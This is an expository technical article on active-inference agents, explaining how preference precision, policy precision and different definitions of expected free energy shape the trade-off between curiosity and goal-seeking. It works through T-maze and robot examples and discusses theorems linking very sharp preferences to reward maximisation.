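# Preference precision in active-inference agents: rigid behaviour, drifting behaviour and control by operators

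## How an active-inference agent chooses its actions

Active inference is a framework for describing living or artificial agents that use probabilistic inference on a model of their world to perceive, learn and act. It comes from theoretical neuroscience. In a 2010 paper, Karl Friston described its parent idea, the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping their observations unsurprising. In 2015 he and his colleagues published the expected free energy, a score for comparing possible courses of action. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) reviews planning methods that all start from this score. Early active-inference models ran in continuous time, but models of decision tasks now usually run in discrete steps. *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) collects the mathematics of the discrete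 version and its uses, which range from simulated eye movements and reading to addictive choice and the video game Doom.

An active-inference agent represents its goals as a probability distribution over what it should observe, called the preference prior, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise a numerical reward. A thermostat using active inference would have a prior under which readings near 20 degrees are probable and readings near 5 are improbable, and it would choose actions that bring its readings close to 20. Its designer has to decide how sharply the prior peaks at 20. This sharpness, called the preference precision, determines how much weight the goal has relative to the other influences on the agent's actions, chiefly the value of information and habit. It therefore also affects whether operators can predict the agent's behaviour and whether they can change it.

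### The model inside the agent

The agent acts in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each time step, the world is in a hidden state that produces an observation, and the agent's action influences the next state. The agent has a generative model of this process, which is a joint probability distribution over states, observations and courses of action.

A small maze shows every part at work. Van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, use one shaped like a T, with four places: the centre, a left arm, a right arm and a spot with a cue. One arm holds a reward and the other a loss. The agent starts in the centre without information about which is which. Its model has these components, under their conventional letters:

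- A, the likelihood, gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state. Entering the arm with the reward produces the reward reading with probability 0.98. The cue always points to the correct side when the agent reads it on the spot; anywhere else, the cue reading is a coin toss.
- B, the transitions, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. A move from the centre always succeeds, and the reward stays where it is.
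- C is the preference prior. Van Oostrum and colleagues give a reward 3 points, no reward 2 and a loss 1.
- D is the belief about the starting state, here half and half between left and right.
- E, the habit prior, gives the probability of each policy before the agent evaluates any consequences. The maze example leaves it flat.

"Policy" here means a sequence of actions, such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm". In reinforcement learning, it means a rule that maps states to actions. To avoid confusion, Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025) call the sequences "plans" in *Decision, Inference, and Information*.

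The letters A, B, C and D are standard, even in teaching material. Heins uses them to build a grid-world agent in *Tutorial 1* of the software library pymdp. A, B and D describe how the world works and can be corrected by experience, whereas C describes how the world ought to turn out and, in the basic scheme, is supplied by the designer. C can range over observations, as in the maze, or over hidden states, as in the simulations in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025).

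The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Van Oostrum and colleagues present the three scores as unnormalised probabilities, but their published results can be reproduced only by applying a softmax to the scores first.) Only the differences between scores matter, because adding a constant to every score does not change the probabilities.

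### Two free energies

An active-inference agent fits its beliefs to the observations it has already received using variational free energy, F. It scores policies by the future observations it expects, using a similarly named quantity, expected free energy, G. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution over hidden states, and the term does not imply that the agent is conscious.

Write Q(s) for the agent's belief about the state and P for its model. Then

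F = KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first to the second. Between a 50/50 distribution and a 90/10 one, it is 0.51 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and 1 bit is 0.693 nats). The other term, −ln P(o), is the surprise of the observation. Since a KL divergence is never negative, F is never less than the surprise, and equals it exactly when Q matches the answer from Bayes' rule. In a maze with eight hidden states, the agent can apply Bayes' rule directly. In larger models that calculation becomes intractable, so the agent lowers F step by step instead.

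F needs an actual observation, so it cannot compare futures. G takes an average over the observations that the model predicts under a policy:

G = −E[ln C(o)] − E[KL(Q(s|o) ‖ Q(s))].

The E before a square bracket denotes an average (the habit prior is also written E). The first term is large when the policy leads to observations that the preference prior makes improbable. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how far the coming observation is expected to shift the agent's belief about the hidden state. Lower G is better, so a policy can do well by satisfying preferences or by being informative. Sweeney and colleagues point out that the two terms can be combined in one sum because both are logarithms of probabilities and are therefore measured in nats.

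The literature just as often writes G in another form:

G = KL[Q(o) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(P(o|s))].

Risk here is the divergence of predicted from preferred observations. The remaining term, ambiguity, is the noise that would be left in the observations even if the agent knew the state. H is entropy, the average surprise of a distribution. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats.

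The two forms give the same number because they group the same three terms differently. Sweeney and colleagues show that G is the average of −ln C(o), minus the entropy of the predicted observations, plus the entropy that remains once the state is known. The first two terms sum to the risk, and the last two sum to minus the information gain. Agents that must also learn A or B get a further term, novelty, which rewards observations that would improve those matrices. Torresan and colleagues include this term.

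Papers differ on how well founded G is. Sweeney and colleagues call it a modelling postulate, like the assumption in decision theory that agents maximise expected utility. Da Costa and colleagues derive it from a stronger premise, that the agent is a system which settles over time into its preferred states. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, argue that such an agent must expect itself to minimise free energy, but concede that this does not determine the formula for G. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* similarly objects that policy choice should follow from variational free energy but usually comes from a separate search procedure. It seems safest to treat G as a design decision. Results about preference precision then hold for agents built around G, whether or not brains work this way.

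### One cycle in the maze

The agent begins in the centre. It observes no reward there, and the cue is uninformative at this distance, so its belief stays evenly split. With four possible moves at each of two steps, it has sixteen policies to consider. For each policy, it uses B to predict states from its current belief, uses A to predict observations from those states, and computes G.

G is a sum over time steps, so each move's contribution can be considered separately. The values below follow from the published set-up and leave out a constant that is the same for every move.

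| First move | Expected log preference | Information gain | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | −1.408 | 0 | 1.408 | 0.15 |
| Left arm | −1.408 | 0.595 | 0.813 | 0.27 |
| Right arm | −1.408 | 0.595 | 0.813 | 0.27 |
| Cue | −1.408 | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.30 |

The moves score equally on preferences, so the agent chooses between them by information gain. An arm gives 3 points or 1 at even odds, an average of 2, and a certain outcome of no reward also scores 2. The cue fully resolves a fifty-fifty question, a gain of 0.693 nats. An arm resolves it with a 2% error rate, so the gain is slightly smaller. In the other form of G, an arm has a risk of 0.715 and an ambiguity of 0.098, which again sum to 0.813.

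The agent picks a policy at random according to these probabilities, carries out only the first action, and starts the cycle again. Suppose it went to the cue, and the cue indicated the right arm. The agent is now certain and has nothing left to learn, so its preferences determine the new probabilities. The right arm has a probability of 0.52, the centre and the cue spot 0.20 each, and the left arm 0.08.

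Under the written rules of the maze, the agent stays in an arm once it enters, but the published probabilities match a maze where it can leave again. Under the written rules, the cue and each arm would have almost equal probabilities, just under 0.29. A person would go to the cue in order to collect the reward afterwards, but the values in the table don't include that benefit, and the information term alone sends the agent to the cue. A policy is a fixed sequence, so "cue, then right arm" still has even odds of a loss when the agent scores it in advance. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) identifies this as a limit of the standard scheme, because G does not represent how later actions would depend on later observations. Planners that search a branching tree of observations and actions remove this limit but need more computation.

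### From scores to a choice

The general choice rule brings in habit and one more parameter, the policy precision γ:

P(π) ∝ E(π) × exp(−γG(π)),

where π is a policy and ∝ means "proportional to". The maze used a flat E and γ = 1. Sweeney and colleagues obtain the rule from a trade-off. Let the agent choose a distribution over policies that keeps the average G low, but charge it 1/γ for every nat by which that distribution diverges from the habit prior. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the formula. When γ is high, departing from habit is cheap and the policy with the lowest G wins. When γ is near zero, habit decides.

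Suppose the agent in the maze has just read the cue and has a habit of staying put, with a prior probability of 0.7 for remaining at the cue spot and 0.1 for each other move. This habit lowers the probability of choosing the right arm from 0.52 to 0.24, even though the agent is certain the reward is there. Raising γ from 1 to 4 then increases the probability to 0.85. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* describes low precision as producing random exploration, which follows from the same rule when the habit prior is flat. Agents can also learn habits from their past behaviour.

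Some versions also subtract F, so that policy probabilities are a softmax of ln E − F − γG. The extra term favours policies that fit the observations so far. Van Oostrum and colleagues find that it affects the choice only if the habit prior ties future actions to past ones and the agent infers its past actions, which agents ordinarily have on record. For example, if the only habitual policies are left-left and right-right, evidence that the last move went left is also evidence about the next one.

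In the last step, the agent turns its policy probabilities into an action. Van Oostrum and colleagues sample from these probabilities. Da Costa and colleagues and Torresan and colleagues add up the probabilities of all policies that prescribe a given action now, and take the action with the largest total. At the cue, with a flat habit prior, the sampling agent enters the right arm about half the time and the other agent enters it every time, even though their preferences, scores and γ are identical. Whether soft preferences make behaviour erratic therefore depends on which rule the agent uses.

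### Three quantities called precision

Precision is the inverse of spread, so a precise distribution concentrates its probability on few outcomes. Active-inference papers use the term for several distributions, three of which matter here.

Preference precision, β, is the sharpness of C, which is proportional to exp(βR), where R is the score of each outcome. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes preference priors as exponentiated rewards, with β equal to 1. Raising β to 4 in the maze turns preferences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 into 0.98, 0.02 and 0.0003. A prior concentrated on one outcome is called a hard goal, and one spread over several is a soft goal. When observations are continuous, the width of a bell curve sets the precision. The agent in *JAXbounce* (2026), a benchmark modelled on the game Pong, has a Gaussian preference centred on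 1 for a signal that registers collisions. If the standard deviation is 1, the log preference for a reading of 0 is half a nat lower than for a reading of 1. If it is 0.1, the difference is 50 nats.

Policy precision, γ, multiplies the whole of G, including information gain, so unlike β it doesn't change the weight of goals relative to information. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* treats γ as the agent's confidence in its policies and mentions midbrain dopamine as a proposed counterpart in the brain. γ is easy to confuse with β because they often have the same effect. Once the agent has read the cue, raising either from 1 to 4 increases the probability of choosing the right arm from 0.52 to 0.96. Before the agent has read the cue, setting β to 4 changes none of the probabilities in the table, since every move has the same expected score, but setting γ to 4 raises the probability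 of choosing the cue from 0.30 to 0.41 and lowers that of the centre to 0.03.

Sensory precision, ζ, belongs to the likelihood A. In *Precision and False Perceptual Inference*, Parr, Benrimoh and colleagues (2018) describe observations as random at zero precision, whatever the state, and completely determined by the state at infinite precision. If the cue in the maze were right only three times in four, reading it would provide 0.131 nats of information instead of 0.693, and the agent would do better to try an arm. Parr and colleagues also simulated a visual search in which a confidently held false belief survived contrary evidence, while the estimated sensory precision fell to accommodate it. A sharp preference prior does not by itself produce this stubbornness about what is true.

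The same symbol can mean different things in different papers. Sajid and colleagues use β for a temperature equal to 1/γ, and *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* uses ζ for policy precision. Below, β always refers to preferences, γ to policy choice and ζ to the senses.

### Rigid, drifting, predictable, responsive

Four terms for behaviour also need precise definitions. They involve an operator, which is the person or higher-level system that sets the agent's preferences and may correct or stop it.

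An agent behaves rigidly when it pursues the set goal whatever else happens, and drifts when curiosity, chance or habit determines its actions. If the maze agent's C is completely flat, the agent has no preference for the reward. It still favours the cue at first, for the information, but after reading the cue it picks among the four places with equal probability.

Behaviour is predictable if someone who has the agent's specification can work out in advance what the agent will do, and responsive if it changes when an operator corrects or stops the agent. These definitions do not tie predictability to rigidity or responsiveness to drift. An agent governed by a strong habit counts as drifting here, but anyone who has seen its habit prior can predict its next action. A weak goal also does not make an agent follow instructions. G has no term for an operator, so a signal to stop reaches the agent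 as one more observation. The signal changes the choice of policy only if the model connects that observation to something the agent prefers, can learn from or habitually does.

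## How preference sharpness trades goals against information

G adds up two things, the expected log preference and the expected information gain, and β multiplies only the first. To see this, give each observation o a score R(o) and set C(o) = exp(βR(o))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all possible observations. Then ln C(o) = βR(o) − ln Z, and

G = −β × E[R] − information gain + ln Z.

Z depends on β and on the list of possible observations, but not on what the agent does. It therefore adds the same amount to the score of every policy, and the softmax ignores it. In a plan of several steps, ln Z enters once per step and still drops out, as long as the agent compares policies of equal length. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, take the same step for preferences over states. What remains is

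G = −β × E[R] − information gain.

So β is the exchange rate between R and information, with one unit of R worth β nats. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, uses the inverse rate, writing the objective as reward plus 1/λ times information gain, where λ is the β used here.

Suppose a robot can either deliver a parcel or inspect a room. Delivering yields R = 1 and no information. Inspecting yields R = 0.5 and settles a fifty-fifty question, which is a gain of 0.693 nats. The scores are

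G(deliver) = −β and G(inspect) = −0.5β − 0.693.

Inspecting and delivering score equally at β = 0.693/0.5 = 1.39. Inspecting scores better below that value, and delivering scores better above it. With a flat habit prior and γ = 1, the chance of inspecting falls gradually, from 0.64 at β = 0.2 to 0.55 at β = 1, 0.14 at β = 5 and about 0.0001 at β = 20. At this γ, the chance never exceeds two-thirds, even with completely flat preferences, because the answer to one fifty-fifty question is worth only 0.693 nats.

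### Reading the rate in published models

Only the product βR affects behaviour. If a designer doubles every R and halves β, the agent does exactly what it did before, so a reported value of β means little without the scale of R.

Many papers omit β and give log preferences directly in nats. The simulated agent in *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference* looks around a scene and then categorises it. Its log preference is 2 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for continuing to look. Without information gain, the agent would prefer answering to looking again only if it were more than two-thirds sure of its answer.

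The amount of information available usually shrinks as the agent learns, so a fixed exchange rate between information and goals can produce curiosity early and goal-seeking later. In *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues (2018) simulated a rat choosing between a safe arm, with a log preference of 2, and a risky arm that gave 4 or −2 with equal probability, for an average of 1. The rat did not know these odds at first. It mostly chose the risky arm for about ten trials, learned the odds, and then preferred the safe arm.

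Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used the same trade-off in a live experiment to find which of 15 questions about American history best separates people with a college education from people without one. They could ask each of 200 participants only five questions. Their preference prior gave a log preference of +0.1 to an answer that matched the participant's education (right from a graduate, wrong from a non-graduate) and −0.1 to a mismatch. In simulations on data from another 200 people, the method identified the best question up to about three times as often as a fixed design, although its success varied with the sharpness they chose.

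They also worked out roughly how long exploration lasts. After n trials of an option with a yes-or-no outcome, one more trial yields about 1/(2n) nats of information. An option that falls short of the best by Δ therefore gets about 1/(2βΔ) trials before the agent drops it. If Δ is 0.1, that is 50 trials at β = 0.1 and 5 trials at β = 1. With ten options whose values have a standard deviation of 0.22, and a budget of 1,000 trials, their formulas imply that an agent with β below about 0.01 would spread its trials almost evenly to the end, and one with β above about 0.52 would have no exploration phase. The derivation is idealised, but it shows that a sensible β depends on the task, including its length.

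### What policy precision changes

Because the policy precision γ multiplies the whole of G, the robot's log-odds of inspecting are γ × (0.693 − 0.5β). The sign of the bracket determines which option is better, and γ determines how reliably the robot picks it.

| β | Chance of inspecting, γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
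| 5 | 0.45 | 0.14 | below 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

The top right entry shows that an agent with flat preferences and a high γ inspects 999 times in 1,000. Anyone who knows its settings can predict what it will do, even though it has no goal. At the other end, an agent with β = 5 and γ = 0.1 has a clear goal, but its choices are nearly random.

Raising β and raising γ have the same effect when the options offer equal information, as in the maze after the agent has read the cue. To tell the two apart, an observer has to give the agent options that offer different amounts of information.

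The rule that γ leaves the ranking unchanged has two exceptions. One is habit, which can outweigh G when γ is low, as it did in the maze. The other arises when the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that start with the same action, as in the standard scheme that Da Costa and colleagues analyse. Suppose one action starts two policies with G = 1.2 each, and another starts one policy with G = 1 and one with G = 3. At γ = 1 the first action has the larger total, because both of its policies have fairly low G. At γ = 10 the second action has the larger total, because the policy with G = 1 is more probable than the other three combined.

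### How the agent infers γ

In many standard schemes, the agent treats γ as another unknown and gives it a gamma distribution, which covers the positive numbers and has two parameters, a shape and a rate. *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivators of attachment under active inference* sets the model up this way. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, a study of people choosing snacks, one version of the model used a shape of 4 and a rate of 1 for everyone, and another fitted a separate prior to each person.

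Schwartenbeck and colleagues set the expected γ to one divided by the rate. (They write the rate as β, which is unrelated to preference sharpness.) A rate of 8 made their simulated rat's choices highly random, and a rate of 1/8 made them highly consistent. Unlike curiosity, this randomness doesn't depend on what the agent is uncertain about, so the agent learns from it only by accident.

The agent updates γ by comparing policy probabilities before and after it takes its observations into account. For γ = 1, *Unveiling the Aha! moment* gives these as a softmax of −G before and a softmax of −G − F after. If the observations shift probability towards policies with a high G, average G rises, and the usual update adds that increase to the rate, which lowers the expected γ. If the observations favour policies with a low G, the expected γ rises.

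At β = 5, the robot's G is 1.81 higher for inspecting than for delivering. With a starting rate of 1, the robot initially gives inspecting a probability of 0.14. If its observations suggest that it may be carrying out the inspection policy, and this probability rises to 0.5, average G goes up by 0.65, the rate becomes 1.65 and γ drops to 0.61. (This is a first pass, and the agent repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.) With the new γ, the robot's chance of choosing an inspection rises from 0.14 to 0.25, even though its preferences haven't changed.

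β and γ are no longer independent settings once the agent infers γ. Sharper preferences spread the values of G further apart, so the same surprise moves γ further. A shift of 0.1 in probability towards the worse policy adds 0.18 to the rate at β = 5 and 0.93 at β = 20. An operator who wants predictable behaviour therefore has a reason to fix γ, since an inferred γ depends on the agent's history as well as its specification.

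### Information for its own sake and information for a purpose

In the deliver/inspect example, the robot never uses what it learns. Most real inspections guide later actions, and this changes how β affects the choice to inspect.

Wei starts from Ronald Howard's 1966 definition of the value of information, which is the amount of reward a decision maker would give up to have an uncertainty resolved. That value comes from better decisions later, so it is measured in reward. It is never negative for an optimal decision maker, who can always ignore what they learn. The information term in G instead credits the agent for changing its beliefs, whether or not the new beliefs improve any decision.

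Now suppose a parcel belongs at one of two doors, with even odds. Delivering it to the right door scores 1, while delivering it to the wrong door scores 0 and loses the parcel. Reading the label first identifies the right door but subtracts 0.1 from the score. The robot would also learn which door was right by delivering the parcel, so curiosity alone is no reason to read the label. It should still read the label, because that raises its expected score from 0.5 to 0.9.

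A planner that branches on future observations captures this because it accounts for picking the right door after reading the label. This gives reading an advantage of 0.4 units of R, or 0.4β nats. The standard planner scores fixed sequences, as in the maze, so it assigns an expected value of only 0.4 to "read the label, then go to the left door", against 0.5 for going to the left door at once. Only the information term favours reading the label. This term counts the answer twice, at the label and again at the door, because the planner's predictions for the second step ignore what the label will reveal. The advantage of reading is therefore 0.693 − 0.1β nats.

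| β | Chance of reading the label, standard planner | Chance of reading the label, branching planner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.9997 |

The figures compare reading the label with going straight to one particular door, at γ = 1. As β rises, the branching planner reads the label more and the standard planner reads it less. A nat that the agent values for its own sake is worth 1/β units of R, which becomes negligible as β rises, while useful information keeps its full value in R. Sharp preferences therefore make a branching planner less curious, but they can make a standard planner act without checking, because curiosity was its only reason to check.

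Wei's main theorem concerns the same gap. It compares two planners with an ideal one that fully accounts for future learning. Both plan as if they'll learn nothing from future observations, but one, the standard active-inference agent, also gets the information term as a bonus. Wei derives an upper limit on how much reward each planner loses compared with the ideal, and the bonus lowers this limit. Wei's title for the result, that expected free energy "approximates" the ideal policy, seems somewhat generous, because lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee smaller losses. The proof also assumes that every action the agents take yields at least 2 nats of information, about as much as settling a question with seven equally likely answers. A yes-or-no question yields at most 0.693 nats, so the theorem doesn't cover the T-maze or either of the robot examples. Wei acknowledges that the assumptions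 are conservative.

The branching version has the opposite problem. It already values useful information correctly, and then adds the information term. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" by information it has no use for unless β is high enough for total reward to outweigh total information gain. The β required depends on the environment.

### Preferences over states

So far R has scored observations. Da Costa and colleagues, Torresan and colleagues and others define preferences over hidden states instead, and then a different quantity sits on the other side of the exchange. Up to a constant,

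G = −β × E[R(s)] − H[Q(s)] + ambiguity.

H[Q(s)] is the entropy of the states that the agent predicts. Da Costa and colleagues interpret it as a tendency to keep options open.

If the agent observes the state directly, ambiguity is zero and the two versions of G agree. Both then reward an agent for going where the outcome is spread out, even if the spread is pure chance. With hidden states, the two versions can disagree sharply. The version with preferences over states penalises noise, which is only sometimes the same as rewarding information. Suppose the first robot's sensor shows nothing at all during delivery. A blank reading contains no noise, so its ambiguity is zero, like that of an accurate reading. Inspecting doesn't change the state, so the entropy of the predicted states is also the same whether or not the robot inspects. With preferences over states, the robot therefore gets no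 credit for inspecting, and it delivers at any β above zero. If the sensor instead shows random readings during delivery, delivering has an ambiguity of 0.693 nats, and the tie at β = 1.39 returns.

### The dispute over the definition of G

Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, list four formulas for G in the literature: risk over states plus ambiguity, risk over observations plus ambiguity, information gain with preference satisfaction, and an entropy with an expected energy. They examined two candidates for a root definition that would yield all four. The first yields all of them, but nobody has justified it, and it restricts what the agent can prefer. The second has a justification but yields only the first and last formulas, so it doesn't cover the score in which β sets how much information is worth relative to preferred outcomes.

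The first candidate requires preferences over observations to be consistent with the agent's model of its sensors, so an agent with inaccurate sensors couldn't have sharp preferences about what it observes. If a sensor is right 75% of the time, no mixture of states produces a "good" reading more often than that, so the reading's probability under the preference prior can't exceed 0.75. The log preferences for good and bad readings can then differ by at most ln 3, or 1.10 nats. With a sensor that is right 98% of the time, the limit is 3.89 nats.

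Another objection concerns the sign of the information term. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) applies variational free energy, the quantity that agents minimise in perception, to future observations. In the resulting score, which the paper calls the free energy of the future, information gain counts as a cost, so an agent that minimised it would have a reason to avoid the inspection. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) sets two conditions for any such extension. Minimising it should bring the agent's beliefs closer to the correct posterior, and it should bound how probable future observations are under the model. The work argues that G meets neither condition and the free energy of the future meets both. If so, curiosity comes from the way G was defined and does not follow from minimising free energy.

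*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) uses yet another score, the free energy of the expected future. It combines information gain with the divergence between preferred observations and those that the agent predicts for each state. When the two terms are added, ambiguity cancels and only the risk over observations is left. The agent then gets credit for any varied observation, including noise. The robot's point of indifference depends on which score its designer picked:

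| Score | Tie if delivering gives a blank reading | Tie if delivering gives a random reading |
|---|---|---|
| G, preferences over observations | β = 1.39 | β = 1.39 |
| G, preferences over states | none, delivering is always better | β = 1.39 |
| Free energy of the expected future | β = 1.39 | none, delivering is always better |

One of the two main replies from defenders of G is that it can be derived from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) derives it as the quantity that describes the most likely paths of a certain class of self-maintaining systems. Wei points out that this derivation assumes the system's future actions and observations have matching entropy, and that we don't yet know whether real environments satisfy this.

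The more recent reply, *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, recovers G, with preferences over states, by minimising ordinary variational free energy on a model with extra "epistemic priors". One prior makes plans more probable if they lead to varied states, another favours states with clear observations, and a third favours observations that teach the agent about its model's parameters. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* extends the method to agents that learn several sets of parameters, and adds a correction that cancels the bonus variational free energy would otherwise give for acting at random.

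This answers the complaint that planning needs separate machinery, but it doesn't really answer the objection about the sign. The epistemic priors are functions of the agent's own current predictions, which is unusual for a prior, and their form was chosen to produce G. They therefore show that a free-energy minimiser can be curious, but not that it has to be. A designer can't set β in isolation, because the same value favours information under one definition, freedom from noise under another, and variety under a third.

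## Very sharp preferences: when the agent becomes a maximiser

As β rises, the reward term in G grows while the other terms stay the same size. In Lemma 14 of their work on reward maximisation, Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite β, every policy that minimises G also maximises expected R. They also prove that if several policies tie on expected R, the agent takes the one whose future states are most varied.

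The lemma covers a fully observed world with finitely many states, where the agent knows the effects of its actions and has preferences over states. There is no ambiguity in such a world, so up to a constant

G = −β × E[R] − H[Q],

where R is now the total over all steps of the plan, and H[Q] is the entropy of the path of states that the agent predicts. Suppose one policy beats another by Δ in expected R. Over T steps among N states, the entropy of a path lies between 0 and T ln N, so the worse policy can make up at most T ln N nats. The better policy's lead is βΔ, which grows without limit. Once β exceeds T ln N/Δ, the better policy has the lower G. There are only finitely many policies, so some finite β is enough for all of them. With eight states, three steps and a smallest gap of 0.1, any β above 62.4 will do. A designer can therefore build a maximiser by accident, without ever writing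 down an infinite number.

Da Costa and colleagues extend the lemma to hidden states, provided that the agent's beliefs follow Bayes' rule exactly. Among equally good policies, the agent then chooses those that lead to varied states and clear observations.

The entropy term that breaks these ties rewards variety even when it is pure chance, so "keeping options open" describes it too favourably. Suppose a robot can park in any of four equally good bays. One action takes it to the first bay, and another takes it to a bay at random. The random action scores better by ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at every β. An operator who wants to know where the robot will be would prefer a rule that favours the first action.

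### Planning more than one step ahead

The lemma compares fixed sequences of actions, but the best behaviour often depends on what happens along the way. The usual standard in control theory is Bellman optimality. A rule that assigns an action to each state is Bellman optimal if no other rule gives a higher expected total reward from any state at any time. Backward induction, which Ernst Zermelo developed in 1913 to analyse chess, finds such a rule by solving the last decision for every possible state, then the one before it, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate this backward reasoning with a shopper who wants to be at the grocery store, so needs to drive there, so puts on shoes.

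In the limit of infinite β, the standard scheme is Bellman optimal when the agent plans one step ahead (their Theorem 15). A one-step policy is a single action, so there are no later choices to get wrong and the lemma applies directly.

The guarantee no longer holds at two steps. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* describes a short route with an obstacle in either its left or its right passage. Suppose the two positions are equally likely and the agent sees the obstacle only after entering. Getting through is worth 1, hitting the obstacle 0, and taking a long way round 0.7.

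| Plan | Expected R | Entropy of the path |
|---|---|---|
| Enter, then go left | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Enter, then go right | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Take the long way | 0.7 | 0 |
| Enter, then take the open passage | 1 | 0.693 |

The last plan is the best, but it isn't a fixed sequence, so the standard scheme never considers it. Suppose each first action starts two sequences and the agent adds up their probabilities. It then enters the short route when β is below 3.47 and takes the long way when β is higher. Once on the short route, it sees the obstacle, replans and avoids it, so it collects 1 at β = 3 but 0.7 at β = 10. As with the parcel's label, sharper preferences remove the standard planner's only reason to make the better first move.

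This failure can occur only when the future is uncertain. In a fully observed, deterministic world, a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a plan that adapts to observations, and the best sequence dominates the sum at high β. The standard scheme then maximises reward over any number of steps.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, introduced a recursive scheme that removes the limit. They took the word "sophistication" from economics, where it means having beliefs about beliefs. A sophisticated agent asks what it would believe after acting, and what it would do then. In a fully observed world, the score of action a in state s is

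G(a, s) = KL[Q(s′) ‖ C(s′)] + E[G(a′, s′)],

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action with the lowest G in that state. The agent works back from the final step, as in backward induction.

By Theorem 16, this scheme is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon as β goes to infinity. Da Costa and colleagues prove it by induction. The one-step case is Theorem 15. Suppose the result holds for horizons one step shorter. Then the agent's later choices are optimal, and only the first action remains to be checked. Unrolling the recursion gives that action a score of −β times the expected total R, minus an entropy term. At high β the reward term outweighs the entropy term, as in the lemma, so the first action is optimal too. In the example above, the sophisticated agent enters the short route at every β.

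When states are hidden, the tree branches over observations. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025) gives a formula in which each action's score is its one-step G plus the average G of the actions that would follow each observation.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* compared the schemes in a small maze with random transitions. A cue shows which of two places is the goal, but the agent then lands somewhere at random and must find its way from there. The correct goal is worth 1, a wrong place −1 and a safe exit 0.33. Over 100 episodes, sophisticated inference reached the correct goal 95% of the time and the standard scheme 12%. Another agent, whose planner could not make later actions depend on later states, visited the cue in every episode but succeeded only once. The results show how much conditional planning matters in this maze, but they do not test the limit of infinite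 β because all the runs used the same preference setting.

### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and which states are rewarding. With hidden states, they also require exact beliefs. The published version of sophisticated inference doesn't generally meet that condition, partly because it saves time by following only branches with a high enough predicted probability. This shortcut can remove a rare disaster from the calculation, however strongly the agent's preferences weigh against it. Da Costa and colleagues don't prove how large the performance gap between the recursive scheme and the standard one is, or how often it occurs, so their theorems don't support their conclusion that the recursive scheme will "vastly outperform" the standard one on most reward tasks.

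The guarantee also covers only the steps the agent plans. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) proves that, in tasks where an agent gathers observations and then commits to an answer, minimising recursive G is the same as maximising reward plus a bonus of 1 per nat of information. The paper presents this weight as derived rather than tuned, but like β, it is hard to interpret without the scale of R.

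In five of their test problems, the agent earned the most reward when the weight was 0.5 or 1, equivalent to a β of 2 or 1. A planner that looked ahead to the end of the task would need no bonus, so the bonus presumably makes up for planning too few steps ahead. An agent with a short horizon can therefore earn less reward if its β is very high.

Cooper and Velasquez also have the agent always take the action with the lowest G, which amounts to an infinite policy precision γ. This limit differs from the one in the theorems, because γ doesn't change the weight of reward relative to information.

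### Whether sharp preferences make an agent fanatical

The word "fanatic" has a narrower meaning in decision theory than in everyday use, where it might describe an agent with a very high β. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper on the subject defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed amount of moral value, some tiny chance of an enormous amount is better. *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows where this can lead, using the example of someone who accepts ten years of happy life with a probability of 0.999, and then a series of trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is below one in 10^21.

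Raising β makes the agent willing to give up more information for the same gain in R. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, an agent with β = 1,000,000 would give up the answer to a fifty-fifty question to raise its chance of success by less than one in a million. Such an agent is better described as single-minded than fanatical, because β multiplies the value of likely and unlikely outcomes alike and so doesn't change how a long shot compares with a sure thing in R.

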